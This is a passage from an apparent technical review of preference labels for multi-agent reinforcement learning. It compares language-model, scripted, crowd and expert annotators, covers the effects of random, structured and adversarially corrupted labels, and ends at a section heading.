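### Asking about each agent

All the labels so far judge the whole team, so the problem of the idle Marine remains. DPM (Kang, Lee and Yun, 2024), whose prompting procedure O-MAPL borrowed, asks a language model to compare two trajectories and also to compare the contributions of individual agents. It uses the answers to learn a reward for each agent, and it did better than its baselines on SMAC.

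The O-MAPL experiments don't test this idea. Bui and colleagues included SL-MARL as an offline counterpart of DPM's two-step approach, but their datasets contain only team labels. The language model's answers about individual agents would also depend heavily on the prompt. If the prompt gave only each unit's final health, a Marine that hid in a corner would look like the best on the team.

A different method by Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, avoids the final state altogether. Their method, LCA (LLM-guided credit assignment), compares two consecutive states instead of two trajectories, and does so separately for each agent:

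1. The prompt explains the team's goal and its main steps. If no description exists, the researcher can infer one from a completed run, by noting the states where the team gained or lost reward.
2. The prompt describes the two states from one agent's point of view, with that agent as "ego" and the others as "teammate".
3. The language model judges whether the agent's action helped the team. If it did, the later state ranks higher, and otherwise the earlier one does.
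4. A scoring function learns from these rankings through the Bradley–Terry formula. The agent's reward for a step is the score of the new state minus the score of the old one, or zero if the agent didn't act.

One agent can therefore earn credit for a step in which another gets a penalty. An idle Marine would earn nothing while its teammates earned rewards, even if it was right to wait.

The prompt tells the model to assume that teammates will do what is best for the team. This matters in Two-Switch, one of the three test environments, where two agents must trigger two switches to open a door. Without the assumption, each agent might keep changing its target in response to the other, or learn to do all the work for a lazy partner.

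Using the difference between scores protects against inconsistent answers. Suppose the researcher asks the model to compare the same two states four times. If the model picks the later state three times, the best-fitting difference is ln 3, or about 1.1. If its answers split two against two, the difference is zero and the agent gets no reward for that step. This doesn't protect against a mistake that the model repeats every time. It also requires more than one query per pair, and the main comparison used only one.

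### A hand-written heuristic against three language models

Lin and colleagues used this method to compare four annotators. One was a heuristic, a ranking function that a person had written for the task. The others were GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, a compressed one with 70 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The environments were:

- Two-Switch, described above, with 4,400 pairs of states.
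- Victim-Rubble, in which one agent heals victims and the other clears rubble, with 2,000 pairs for each agent. Two pieces of rubble block the way to one victim, and a third blocks nothing.
- Pistonball, in which five pistons move up and down to push a ball to the left, with 1,000 pairs.

They trained three policies with different seeds for each annotator:

| Annotator | Two-Switch | Victim-Rubble | Pistonball |
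|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | Best possible return | Best possible return, slightly slower than GPT-4o | Best policy, fast |
| GPT-4o | Best possible return | Best possible return | Slower, some useful policies |
| Llama 3.1 70B, compressed | Slower | Best possible return | Best policy, fast |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No useful policy | Best possible return | Best policy, fast |

No annotator was best on every task. The smallest model failed in Two-Switch but beat GPT-4o in Pistonball, so neither size nor general ability predicts which model will label a given task well.

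In Victim-Rubble, the heuristic always favored clearing the blocking rubble first. That is usually right, but early in training the agent often wandered up to rubble that wasn't blocking anything, and clearing it on the spot would have been quicker than coming back later. The rule's author had the ideal route in mind and hadn't planned for an agent that strayed from it. GPT-4o judged each situation separately and did slightly better.

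In Pistonball, GPT-4o had trouble with how the pistons move the ball. The heuristic didn't, because the person who wrote it knew the physics. A longer explanation in the prompt might have fixed GPT-4o's problem.

Querying twice per pair also helped a weaker model, the compressed Llama. Policies trained with its labels learned faster and reached the best possible return in Two-Switch. Lin and colleagues then tested the effect of repeated queries with deliberately flipped labels.

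This is a cleaner comparison than O-MAPL's, because the rule and the language models answer the same kind of question about each agent's action. It is also much smaller, with simple environments, two to five agents and three seeds. Lin and colleagues present learning curves but don't report how often each model's rankings matched the heuristic's. They treat the heuristic as an estimate of the correct ranking, but they say it was wrong in some Victim-Rubble situations, so a high match rate wouldn't have shown which annotator was right. They also call the heuristic's output "human" rankings, but the rankings came from a function that a person wrote, so in this comparison it is another rule.

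## Experiments and proofs on wrong labels

Researchers can test how many wrong labels training tolerates by starting from correct labels and flipping a known share of them. Swapping one annotator for another doesn't show this, because nobody knows how often each annotator was wrong. Lin and colleagues ran the flipping test on LCA, their method that ranks consecutive states separately for each agent. They treated the hand-written heuristic's rankings as correct and flipped 30% or 20% of them at random, leaving labels that were 70% or 80% accurate. To simulate asking about every pair four times, they flipped labels in four copies of the data.

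In Two-Switch, one set of labels at 70% accuracy produced no useful policy. Four sets at 70% produced some useful policies, and four sets at 80% reached the best possible return. Four sets also beat one in Victim-Rubble and Pistonball, but by a smaller margin. These results come from learning curves over three seeds, without exact figures.

### One answer or four

The extra answers help because LCA's reward, the difference between two state scores, shrinks towards zero when the answers conflict. If a share c of the answers favours the new state, the best-fitting difference is ln(c / (1 − c)). Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) proved this shrinkage in *Navigating Noisy Feedback* for the single-agent method that LCA extends.

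The table shows what four independent answers do to the reward for one step that helped the team:

| Answers that favour the new state | Reward | Chance at 70% accuracy | Chance at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | Large and positive | 24% | 41% |
| 3 of 4 | +1.1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 of 4 | 0 | 26% | 15% |
| 1 of 4 | −1.1 | 8% | 3% |
| 0 of 4 | Large and negative | 1% | 0.2% |

When each answer is 70% accurate, 30% of helpful steps are penalized with one answer and about 8% with four. With four answers, another 26% get neither a reward nor a penalty, which slows learning but doesn't mislead the agent.

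A majority vote works on the same principle. If three independent labels are each correct 70% of the time, all three are correct with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two are correct with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is correct 78.4% of the time. With five labels the majority is correct 83.7% of the time, and with eleven about 92%.

Even very inaccurate labels can be enough if there are many of them. In the single-agent work, Lin and colleagues simulated labels with 60% accuracy for a grid world with two locked doors. With ten answers per pair, the average return rose from zero to almost the best possible. Ten such answers have a correct majority 63% of the time, a tie 20% and a wrong majority 17%.

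Some averaging happens even with one answer per pair, because the scoring function learns from many similar pairs. In a simpler grid world with one locked door, Llama 3 70B ranked 89% of 1,000 pairs correctly, and the scoring function trained on its rankings ordered 97% correctly. Llama 3 8B ranked only 54% correctly, and the scoring function trained on its rankings reached just 55%, since the model's answers contained little signal to average.

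Neither set of experiments separates the benefit of repeated answers from the benefit of more labels. The budget for four answers per pair could instead be used to label four times as many pairs once each. That might work as well or better where new pairs are easy to collect.

### Mistakes that repeat

The arithmetic above assumes that errors are independent. Random flips satisfy this assumption by design, but a script doesn't. The return rule gives the same label every time, so running it three times doesn't correct a wrong label. If a language model errs on the same 30% of pairs every time, its majority vote is still only 70% accurate. LCA would amplify these mistakes, because four identical wrong answers produce the largest wrong reward in the table.

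Real models probably make both kinds of mistake. Suppose a model is always wrong on 15% of pairs and right 82.4% of the time on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 70%. A majority of three answers would then be right 78.0% of the time, almost the same as if all its mistakes were independent. But with more answers the accuracy would approach only 85%, while with independent mistakes it would approach 100%. A small improvement from asking again therefore doesn't show that most of the mistakes are random.

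Lin and colleagues found signs of both kinds of error. When they asked Mixtral, an open model, about each pair five times, policies learned faster and earned more reward in all four tasks. But on Hopper, they prompted the models to compare the robot's speed in two states, and the weaker models' rankings encouraged moving faster instead of just moving forward. Repeating the question wouldn't fix a misunderstanding of the goal. Position bias also repeats if the order stays the same, so the second query should reverse the order.

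Different models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of asking several of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

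Kohli measures the loss with a formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with φ = 0.391 give 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. On a pairwise preference task, the panel was equivalent to 2.0 votes.

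*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a weaker correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, even when they came from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already reported that accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models beat the best single model by 0.06 points.

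None of these panels judged trajectories, so the correlations could differ for StarCraft battles. A return script and a language model might share fewer mistakes than two language models do, but this is less likely if the prompt contains only the quantities the script adds up.

### From 10% to 40% wrong

B-Pref (2021) was the first systematic test of wrong labels in preference-based reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues trained two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, with each of their simulated teachers. Both algorithms did fairly well when every label was correct, but often did poorly with the teacher that flips 10% of its labels and with the one that makes more mistakes on close pairs. Ties and discarded pairs did not hurt performance in this way, and on Quadruped, a four-legged walking robot, they sometimes worked better than a full set of perfect labels.

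*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites B-Pref as evidence that 10% wrong labels can dramatically reduce performance. Its own results for PEBBLE suggest that this depends on the task. On Walker, a two-legged robot, PEBBLE's return was 877 with perfect labels, 749 with 10% wrong and 431 with 30% wrong. On Button Press, its success rate was 100%, 93% and 22% at the same error rates. Performance was worse with 30% wrong labels than with 10% even though those runs had twice as many labels.

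RIME tries to remove the wrong labels during training. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so that a wrong label should look surprising to a partly trained reward model. At each update, RIME does the following:

1. It computes the penalty −ln P for every label, where P is the probability that the reward model gives to that label.
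2. It trains on the labels whose penalty is below a lower threshold.
3. It flips a label and trains on the flipped version if the penalty exceeds 3 × ln 10, or about 6.9. This means that the model gave the label a probability below 1 in 1,000.
4. It leaves out the labels in between.

The lower threshold depends on ρ, the largest penalty among the labels that RIME trusted in the previous update. The base threshold is −ln ρ + ρ/2. If ρ is 0.1, this is about 2.35, so RIME would drop labels to which the reward model gives a probability below about 9.5%. RIME adds an allowance, which shrinks during training, to avoid discarding correct labels on unfamiliar behaviour. It also trains the reward model on a reward for novelty before the first labels arrive, because an untrained model can't detect surprising labels.

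With a fixed number of labels, RIME's results held up until about 20% of the labels were wrong:

| Task | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 30% wrong, twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Quadruped (return) | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Button Press (success rate) | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% |

The last column fits a rough rule for random errors. Flipping a share ε of the labels multiplies their average signal by 1 − 2ε, so reaching the same certainty takes about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% errors, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. Going from 20% to 30% should therefore take a little more than twice as many labels, and doubling them brought RIME most of the way back to its results at 20%.

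Training on a large dataset can still work when many labels are randomly wrong. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random draws from the Bradley–Terry model changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend predicted by the study's theory still appeared, although slightly less cleanly. These errors are milder than RIME's flips because they fall mostly on close pairs. The dataset was also much larger than those in RIME's runs on Walker, which had at most 1,000 labels.

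Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME on human labels. Five students with no knowledge of robotics labelled 100 pairs for a one-legged robot that was supposed to do backflips, and nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward function written by experts. RIME still trained the robot to do consecutive backflips. By the rule above, 100 labels with 40% random errors are worth about four correct ones, which seems too few to teach backflips. The students probably disagreed with the reward function mostly on close pairs, or saw something in the backflips that the function didn't measure.

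### Mistakes that follow a pattern

RIME's filter is designed for errors that stand out. If a labeller makes the same kind of mistake throughout, the reward model can learn the mistake as a pattern, and the wrong labels no longer look surprising. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* by tying label errors to features of the trajectories. They used error rates from 10% to 40% on simulated robots, including Walker and Quadruped. In one version, errors were more likely when the two trajectories being compared were similar, and in another they depended on how strongly each robot drove its joints.

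In some of these settings, RIME did much worse than with random flips, and methods without a filter beat it in most of them. On Walker, however, RIME handled structured errors tied to joint forces better than random ones, and its advantage grew with the error rate.

Another version flips the labels of the pairs that the reward model is least certain about. RIME should have difficulty detecting these flips, because when the model gives both options a probability of one half, either label has a penalty of only ln 2 (about 0.69), normally well below the threshold for dropping it. The flips can still do real damage, because a pair the model is unsure about may have a clear winner under the true reward.

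Li and colleagues also used language models as teachers and found that their errors resembled the structured kind. RIME's benefit with random flips may therefore not carry over to LLM labels. *TREND* (2025) reports that up to 40% of a vision-language model's labels were wrong. To handle this, it trains three reward models that teach each other and adds a few expert demonstrations. The success rate on Drawer Open rose by more than 40%. The demonstrations may matter more than the three models because they don't come from the labeller and so don't share its mistakes.

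### Labels that never contradict each other

Perfectly consistent labels cause a different problem, because the Bradley–Terry fit keeps improving as the gap between the learned rewards grows. The loss is about 0.007 for a gap of 5 and about 0.00005 for a gap of 10, but it never reaches zero.

The same is true of a whole dataset if a reward function ranks every pair the way the return script did. Multiplying all its rewards by ten leaves the ranking unchanged and lowers the penalty on every pair, so there is no best fit, and training pushes the rewards apart for as long as it runs. A few contradictory labels would stop this. If 10% of the labels on similar pairs point the other way, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2.

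Another remedy, besides the extra term in O-MAPL's objective, is to limit the reward model's output. Lee and colleagues pass it through the tanh function, which keeps each step's reward between −1 and 1. This prevents infinite rewards, but two totals over 50 steps can still differ by almost 100, so the model's preference predictions can still be overconfident.

Another remedy, label smoothing, trains the model to treat every label as slightly uncertain. Cheng and colleagues replaced each certain label with a 95% preference, so the gap between predicted returns that minimizes the loss is at most ln 19, or about 2.9. Smoothing didn't help in their test with 30% of labels flipped, where PEBBLE's return on Walker was 425 with smoothing and 431 without it. Smoothing changes correct and wrong labels in the same way, so a wrong label still favors the worse trajectory.

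### Right for the team, wrong for one agent

A team label can be correct and still mislead the training of an individual agent. In the 2s3z example from Kou and colleagues, two of the five agents followed their better policy in the rejected segment. Lin and colleagues describe the same problem for states. If one agent helps the team while another harms it, their effects cancel out, and there is no clear way for a language model to rank the joint state.

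The data that Kou and colleagues made for 2s3z allow a rough estimate of how often a team label is wrong for an individual agent. Suppose again that one, two and three medium agents are equally common, that the team label always favours the battle with more medium agents, and that chance decides ties. Then, among agents whose level differs between the two battles, the label favours the wrong battle about 31% of the time. For these agents, a perfect team label is about as reliable as LCA's labels with 30% of them flipped.

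These errors average out with enough pairs, but only if each agent plays with many different teammates. A Marine that always stands idle behind the same four strong teammates keeps winning, so more battles with that team only strengthen the false conclusion that standing idle helps.

Kou and colleagues' method, AMADPO, uses the per-agent labels to reduce the problem. A preference predictor learns from both kinds of label and gives each agent a weight that reflects how well it played. In the preferred segment, the policies move mostly towards the agents with high weights. In the rejected segment, AMADPO reverses the weights, so the policies move away mostly from the agents that played badly. Without this reversal, they would move away mostly from the best agents in the rejected segment. Removing the reversal lowered the average return on 8m_vs_9m from 9.46 to 6.82 with the low-quality data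 and from 11.3 to 7.86 with the medium-quality data. On MMM2, it lowered the return by about 2 points on both datasets.

On 20 of 24 datasets, AMADPO also beat two methods that weight all agents equally. Its average return was 9.6, against 7.1 and 6.1 for the other two. It had an additional 3,000 pairs labelled by its own predictor, which may explain part of the gap. Kou and colleagues also gave the per-agent labels to four methods that train a separate reward model, but on 20 of the 24 datasets the labels alone were not enough for any of the four to match AMADPO.

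### What the recordings must contain

The fixed team with the idle Marine illustrates a more general problem, which is that labels can only teach what the recordings show. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for games in which the agents may have different interests. They want to find a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its policy alone. Recordings of the equilibrium are not enough to find it, because the recordings must also cover what happens when one agent alone departs from it, which they call unilateral coverage.

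A small game shows why. Two agents each go left or right, and the recordings contain only rounds in which both went the same way, with 1 point for each agent. Two different games fit these recordings:

- In game A, if the agents split up, the one that went left gets 2 points and the other gets 0. Both going left is an equilibrium, but both going right is not, since either agent would gain by switching to left.
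- In game B, the agent that went right gets the 2 points, so both going right is the equilibrium.

The recordings include the equilibrium of each game, but they don't show which game the agents are playing. Only a round in which the agents split up could show that.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that rewards and next-state probabilities are linear functions of known features and that each agent's labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. The algorithm in the proof is also too slow to use in practice.

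The requirement is probably weaker for SMAC, where all agents share one reward. Such a team can count as a single agent that chooses joint actions, and earlier proofs show that recordings of the best policy are enough for a single agent. Varied data still seems to help in practice. Zhang and colleagues got considerably better results on Overcooked and three small games by adding trivial trajectories to expert ones. One reason may be that two expert runs look so similar that the reward model learns very little from a label comparing them.

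### A bound on the harm

The AISTATS 2026 paper *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* assumes that some of the data is wrong and bounds the damage. It extends a single-agent result from 2024, *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. An attacker sees the whole dataset and may change a fraction ε of the samples in any way, trajectories as well as labels. The remaining samples follow the same assumptions as in Zhang and colleagues' proof. The bound covers both systematic and random errors if they affect at most a fraction ε of the samples.

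The paper measures harm by the Nash gap, which adds up how much each agent could gain by changing its policy alone. The bound depends on what the recordings cover:

- If they cover every direction in the feature space well, the harm grows roughly in proportion to ε.
- If they cover only an equilibrium and each agent's solo departures from it, the harm grows with √ε.

With 1% of samples corrupted, these factors are 0.01 and 0.1, so a small amount of corruption is much more harmful when coverage is poorer. Finding a Nash equilibrium is also computationally intractable in general. The paper therefore gives a faster algorithm for a weaker goal, a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, agents follow shared random recommendations, and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore them.

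A second term in both bounds shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of samples, but more data does not change the term with ε. This is the main difference from random flips, whose effect fades as the number of labels grows. An attacker, or a labeller with a consistent bias, can make the data look as if they came from a different reward function.

The method also requires ε to be known in advance, and the constants in the bound are large. For an equilibrium and its solo departures, the main term is H^(5/2) × n × d^(3/4) × √ε, where H is the number of steps, n the number of agents and d the number of features. In a 36-step battle with five agents, a single feature and all other constants set to 1, this term is 38,880 × √ε, while the largest possible Nash gap is 360. The bound is therefore useful only if fewer than about 1 in 12,000 samples are wrong, so a dataset of 2,000 pairs would have to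 contain no wrong samples.

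## Comparisons with labels given by people

The experiments on wrong labels measured mistakes against a return or a hand-written heuristic. Both are rules, so the experiments can't show how often a person would have chosen differently. Measuring that requires people to label the same trajectories as the rule or the model. No such comparison seems to cover a cooperating team, so the evidence comes from single robots, video games and cars.

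### Where people and scripts disagree

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, collected labels from people and from a scripted teacher for pairs of three-second clips of simulated robots. They watched the videos and labelled the pairs themselves, following written instructions, while the scripted teacher used the return rule. The researchers call the disagreement "quite high" in every task, but they plot the rates without giving numbers. The closest published figure comes from RIME's backflip test, where nearly 40% of the students' labels contradicted an expert-written reward function.

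In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal. In one pair of clips, the scripted teacher favoured the one in which the robot was closer to the goal, but the person chose the other because the closer robot had flipped over. Under the instructions, a robot that has fallen or is moving away from the goal ranks lower even if it is nearer. The person's label better predicts which robot will reach the goal.

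The script's choice is also odd because AntMaze, as the paper describes it, gives no reward until the robot is within a set distance of the goal. If a script adds up rewards, two clips that both end further away tie at zero. Either the flipped robot was already within that distance or the script used a denser reward. If many pairs did tie, some of the disagreement reflects arbitrary tie-breaking rather than a failure to understand the clip.

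The human labels also follow a rule, which the researchers wrote down for themselves. They don't report how often two people gave the same label, so there is no baseline for judging the disagreement.

Kim and colleagues then trained policies on each set of labels, using three types of reward model. The simplest scores each step on its own, the second takes earlier steps into account, and the third, Preference Transformer, also gives more weight to important moments. For the robot arm, the policy's score is its success rate. For the other tasks, a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

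| Tasks (four in each group) | Reward model | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Step by step | 26 | 20 |
| AntMaze | With memory | 39 | 24 |
| AntMaze | Preference Transformer | 50 | 49 |
| Walking and hopping | Step by step | 80 | 62 |
| Walking and hopping | With memory | 86 | 71 |
| Walking and hopping | Preference Transformer | 80 | 84 |
| Robot arm | Step by step | 77 | 73 |
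| Robot arm | With memory | 73 | 69 |
| Robot arm | Preference Transformer | 78 | 75 |

The two simpler models did worse with human labels than with scripted labels in all three groups, while Preference Transformer did about equally well with both. A person may reject a clip because of a single fall, which is hard to express as a sum of separate step rewards. Scripted labels are computed from such sums. The comparison also slightly favours the scripted labels, because the scores measure the environment's reward, which the script uses to judge clips.

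People can also label behaviour that has no reward function. With 300 human labels, the researchers taught a one-legged robot to do double backflips.

### Algorithms that react differently to the two kinds of label

An, Lee and colleagues (2023) found a difference in the opposite direction in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. Their method, DPPO, trains the policy to act more like the preferred clip than the rejected one, without learning a reward. They compared it with Preference Transformer's reward model combined with two standard algorithms, IQL and CQL. With human labels, the average scores on six walking, hopping and running tasks were 79 for DPPO, 68 for IQL and 62 for CQL. With scripted labels, DPPO and IQL scored about the same as with human labels, but CQL scored much lower.

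An and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't treat scripted and human labels as interchangeable. An algorithm can therefore look better or worse on a benchmark with scripted labels than it would with human labels. This matters for O-MAPL because Bui and colleagues ranked their five algorithms without any human labels.

However, results vary a lot even when the labels stay the same. An and colleagues reran Preference Transformer with IQL on the human labels that Kim and colleagues released. They got 43 on one walking dataset, where the original score was 71, and 60 on one hopping dataset, where it was 85. These gaps are larger than most of the differences between human and scripted labels. An and colleagues also left out AntMaze because of what they call a crucial bug in its implementation, which casts some doubt on the AntMaze scores above.

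### Labels from a crowd

Researchers who label their own clips know what they want the robot to do. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, paid about 100 people with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics to label clips, and released the resulting datasets for 30 tasks. Each worker received a task description, the judging standards and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers also mixed in pairs they had already labelled, and discarded the work of people who got too many of these wrong.

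The researchers tested this procedure on a driving task in which a car turns left at a junction. With the examples and the filter, the workers agreed with the researchers on 98% of labels. But the filter keeps only people who agree with the researchers, so it accounts for part of this agreement. The result shows that lay workers can learn to apply someone else's standard, but it is little evidence of whether they would have chosen that standard themselves.

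Yuan and colleagues trained driving policies on three sources of reward. One was a hand-written reward function, and the other two were reward models fitted to scripted and crowd labels. The simulator supports many agents, but here the policy controls one car in traffic. These are the success rates, averaged over three training runs:

| Task | Hand-written reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
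|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Left turn | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Cut-in | 85% | 81% | 80% |
| Average | 70% | 63% | 71% |

Crowd labels helped most in the left turn, perhaps because of how the hand-written reward is calculated. It subtracts 0.3 points for each 0.1-second step, or 3 points per second, and adds points for distance travelled. A car that waits behind a stopped vehicle therefore earns less than one that drives on, unless the clip includes the resulting collision, which carries a 40-point penalty. In Yuan and colleagues' example, the car trained on the hand-written reward hit the vehicle in front, while the car trained on crowd labels stopped and waited.

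Results on other tasks were mixed. In each of five Atari games, policies trained on crowd labels had a higher average score than those trained on scripted labels, but the margin was clear only in Breakout (33.5 against 3.0) and Q*bert (about 11,300 against 8,200). On nine tasks with walking, hopping and running robots, the result depended on the algorithm and the reward model. With IQL and a simple reward model, policies trained on either kind of label scored about 73. With TD3BC, policies scored 52 with crowd labels and 75 with scripted ones, but when a transformer reward model was used, they scored 72 with crowd labels and 63 with scripted ones.

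### Noise or real differences between people

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, used the Uni-RLHF labels to test active reward learning, in which the algorithm picks the pairs whose labels should be most informative instead of drawing pairs at random. They tested five ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty due to limited data. With simulated labels and 60 queries per task, picking pairs by their expected information did at least as well as random choice for all five. With the crowd labels, none of the five beat random choice or predicted unseen labels well.

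Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers had different preferences, which a single reward function can't represent. The rule for selecting which pairs to ask about could make this worse. It favors pairs with high expected information, meaning those for which candidate reward models make confident but contradictory predictions. For example, if one candidate rewards speed and gives clip A a 95% chance of being preferred, while another rewards balance and gives it 5%, asking about the pair gives about 0.71 bits of expected information. If both gave 50%, asking would give none. If half the workers care about speed and half about balance, the algorithm uses its queries on the pairs that divide them, and their answers cancel out.

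Ordinary noise is a weaker explanation, at least if the simulated labels were noisy too. In their main description, Zhou and Biyik draw these labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which includes mistakes on close pairs, but an appendix describes a script that always picks the higher return. Careless mistakes on easy pairs, which are a different kind of noise, could still explain the result.

A third possibility is that the crowd judged the clips by events that the reward models in this study can't represent, because they score steps one at a time. This could happen even if one consistent person had given all the labels. The simplest model in the Preference Transformer experiments also scores steps one at a time, and it also had trouble with human labels.

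Results from Yuan and colleagues suggest that active learning can work with human labels. They collected 100 new crowd labels for each selection method on two tasks. When they picked the pairs on which several reward models disagreed, the policy's score rose from 47 to 64 on AntMaze and from 43 to 63 on hopping. However, they ran each method only three times and measured the final policy instead of predicted labels. The common instructions and the filter should also have reduced differences in taste among the labelers.

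Asking each person to label the same pair several times would show whether disagreement comes from noise or from differing preferences. If one person's answers vary, that is noise, which more labels will average out. If two people each stick to opposite answers, their preferences differ, and more labels would only give a more precise estimate of the crowd's average, which may match nobody's preference.

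### How closely language models match people

GPT-4.1 matched the known reward on all 100 Darkroom pairs from Dong and colleagues, but a model can do this and still disagree with people. The natural baseline for a model's agreement with people is how often people agree with each other, which few studies report.

*$R^3$* (2026) compares scores given by models and people to 100 answers from a model that reasons about robot scenes. Three people scored each answer, and their majority score served as the reference. Individual people matched it on 94.7 answers on average, GPT-5.6 Sol on 93, Gemini 3.6 Flash on 91 and a Qwen model on 90. The average for people is inflated because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. If no answer split the three people three ways, two people agreed with each other on about 89 answers on average, roughly as often as the models agreed with the majority.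 Scoring these answers was a simpler task than choosing between two trajectories.

The best evidence on trajectories comes from driving. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) paired the path that a human driver took with an alternative and asked which was better. It compared people's choices with EPDMS, a standard rule-based score that combines safety, lane keeping, progress and comfort. In one set of 503 test pairs, the human driver made less progress than the alternative, and both paths scored perfectly on every other rule. EPDMS therefore always favours the alternative, but the annotator chose the human driver's path in 304 pairs, so EPDMS agreed with the annotator on only 40%.

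GPT-5 matched the annotator on 82% of these pairs, using instructions distilled from the annotator's guideline. It did much better than the rule, but Song and colleagues had selected situations in which the rule often fails. The lead author labelled the whole test set and discarded ambiguous pairs, so it is unknown whether a second person would have matched the labels more often than GPT-5 did.

Song and colleagues also trained their own model, which reached 76% on the full test set. A labeller that recognised the human driver's path and always chose it would have scored 78% (912 of 1,166 pairs), so high agreement on this test might come partly from recognising human driving.

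*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether the driving in two-second clips was reasonable for the situation. The clips were chosen from human driving that the rules scored low. In a test set of 1,083 clips, people judged 23.3% to be failures. The table shows how well several automatic judges matched people's labels. AUC is the chance that a judge scores a random reasonable clip above a random failure, so random guessing gives 50%.

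| Judge | Accuracy (pass mark 0.7) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "reasonable" | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| EPDMS | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 65.7% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 48.6% |
| DriveJudge, larger version | 80.9% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.4's accuracy is unimpressive compared with the first row, and its AUC shows that it could not distinguish good driving from bad on these clips. GPT-5 did much better in DriveCritic, where it compared two paths and had a detailed guideline, so the format and instructions probably matter more than the model's version.

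Three robotics papers suggest what makes pairs of trajectories hard to label. *PRIMT* (2025) measured accuracy against expert human labels. A model that looked at images did better when the trajectories differed more in space, and a model that read text did better when they differed more over time. In *VARP* (2025), a model that saw only the final images was right on 68% of pairs with nearly identical endings, which people also found hard to judge. Drawing each trajectory's path onto the image raised this to 84%. *DAPPER* (2025) reports that vision-language models tend to be overconfident when they label in place of people. For a team, drawing every unit's path onto one frame would be a simple way to show, for example, that a Marine never left its corner.

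### A simulated user for a swarm of boats

*Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a team of five unmanned boats defending an island against five faster attackers. The labeller marks each boat in an episode as good or poor, and the Bradley–Terry formula then compares every good boat with every poor one. An episode with three good boats and two poor ones gives six comparisons, and an idle boat gets its own poor mark.

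They tested one criterion at each of three levels:

- For a single boat, the criterion was to stay inside a set area.
- For pairs of boats, it was to avoid crossing each other's paths in a risky way.
- For the team, it was to assign one boat to each attacker.

They trained a reward model for each criterion on 10,000 episodes, then used it together with the original reward to fine-tune the boats' policy.

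| Criterion | Reward model accuracy, team labels | Reward model accuracy, per-agent labels | Criterion met, before and after | Island defended, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set area | 99.9% | 99.9% | 67.7% → 72.4% | 85.3% → 84.7% |
| Crossing | 80.6% | 99.3% | 38.6% → 45.0% | 85.3% → 89.5% |
| Assignment | 84.0% | 94.7% | 51.6% → 59.9% | 85.3% → 88.7% |

Per-agent labels helped most where boats had to take account of one another, which is good evidence for labelling agents separately.

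The researchers use what they call an LLM evaluator in place of a human user, but its labels are rule-based. ChatGPT wrote a script that labelled the episode logs by fixed criteria, and the model didn't judge any episodes itself. The same script then measured how well the fine-tuned boats met the user's preferences.

A simulated user can't be used to validate itself in this way. Suppose the script flagged every pair of boats whose paths intersect, even if they passed the same point a minute apart. The reward model would learn to penalise harmless crossings, the boats would take detours to avoid them, and the script's results would improve. An experienced boat operator might think the boats were navigating worse than before. The column for criteria met would look the same whether or not the script matched the operator's view.

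The scores show that the method can transfer a criterion from labels to a policy, and the defence rate is an independent check because it comes from the game. The robustness test is not independent, because it used the script's own labels. Flipping 10% of them lowered the reward model's accuracy by at most about 4 points, but this does not measure how often a person would disagree with the script. The paper's motivation is expert intuition that is hard to write down, yet all three criteria were simple enough for a script. Operators could provide a human check by comparing videos from before and after fine-tuning without knowing which was which.

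### The arguments over replacing people

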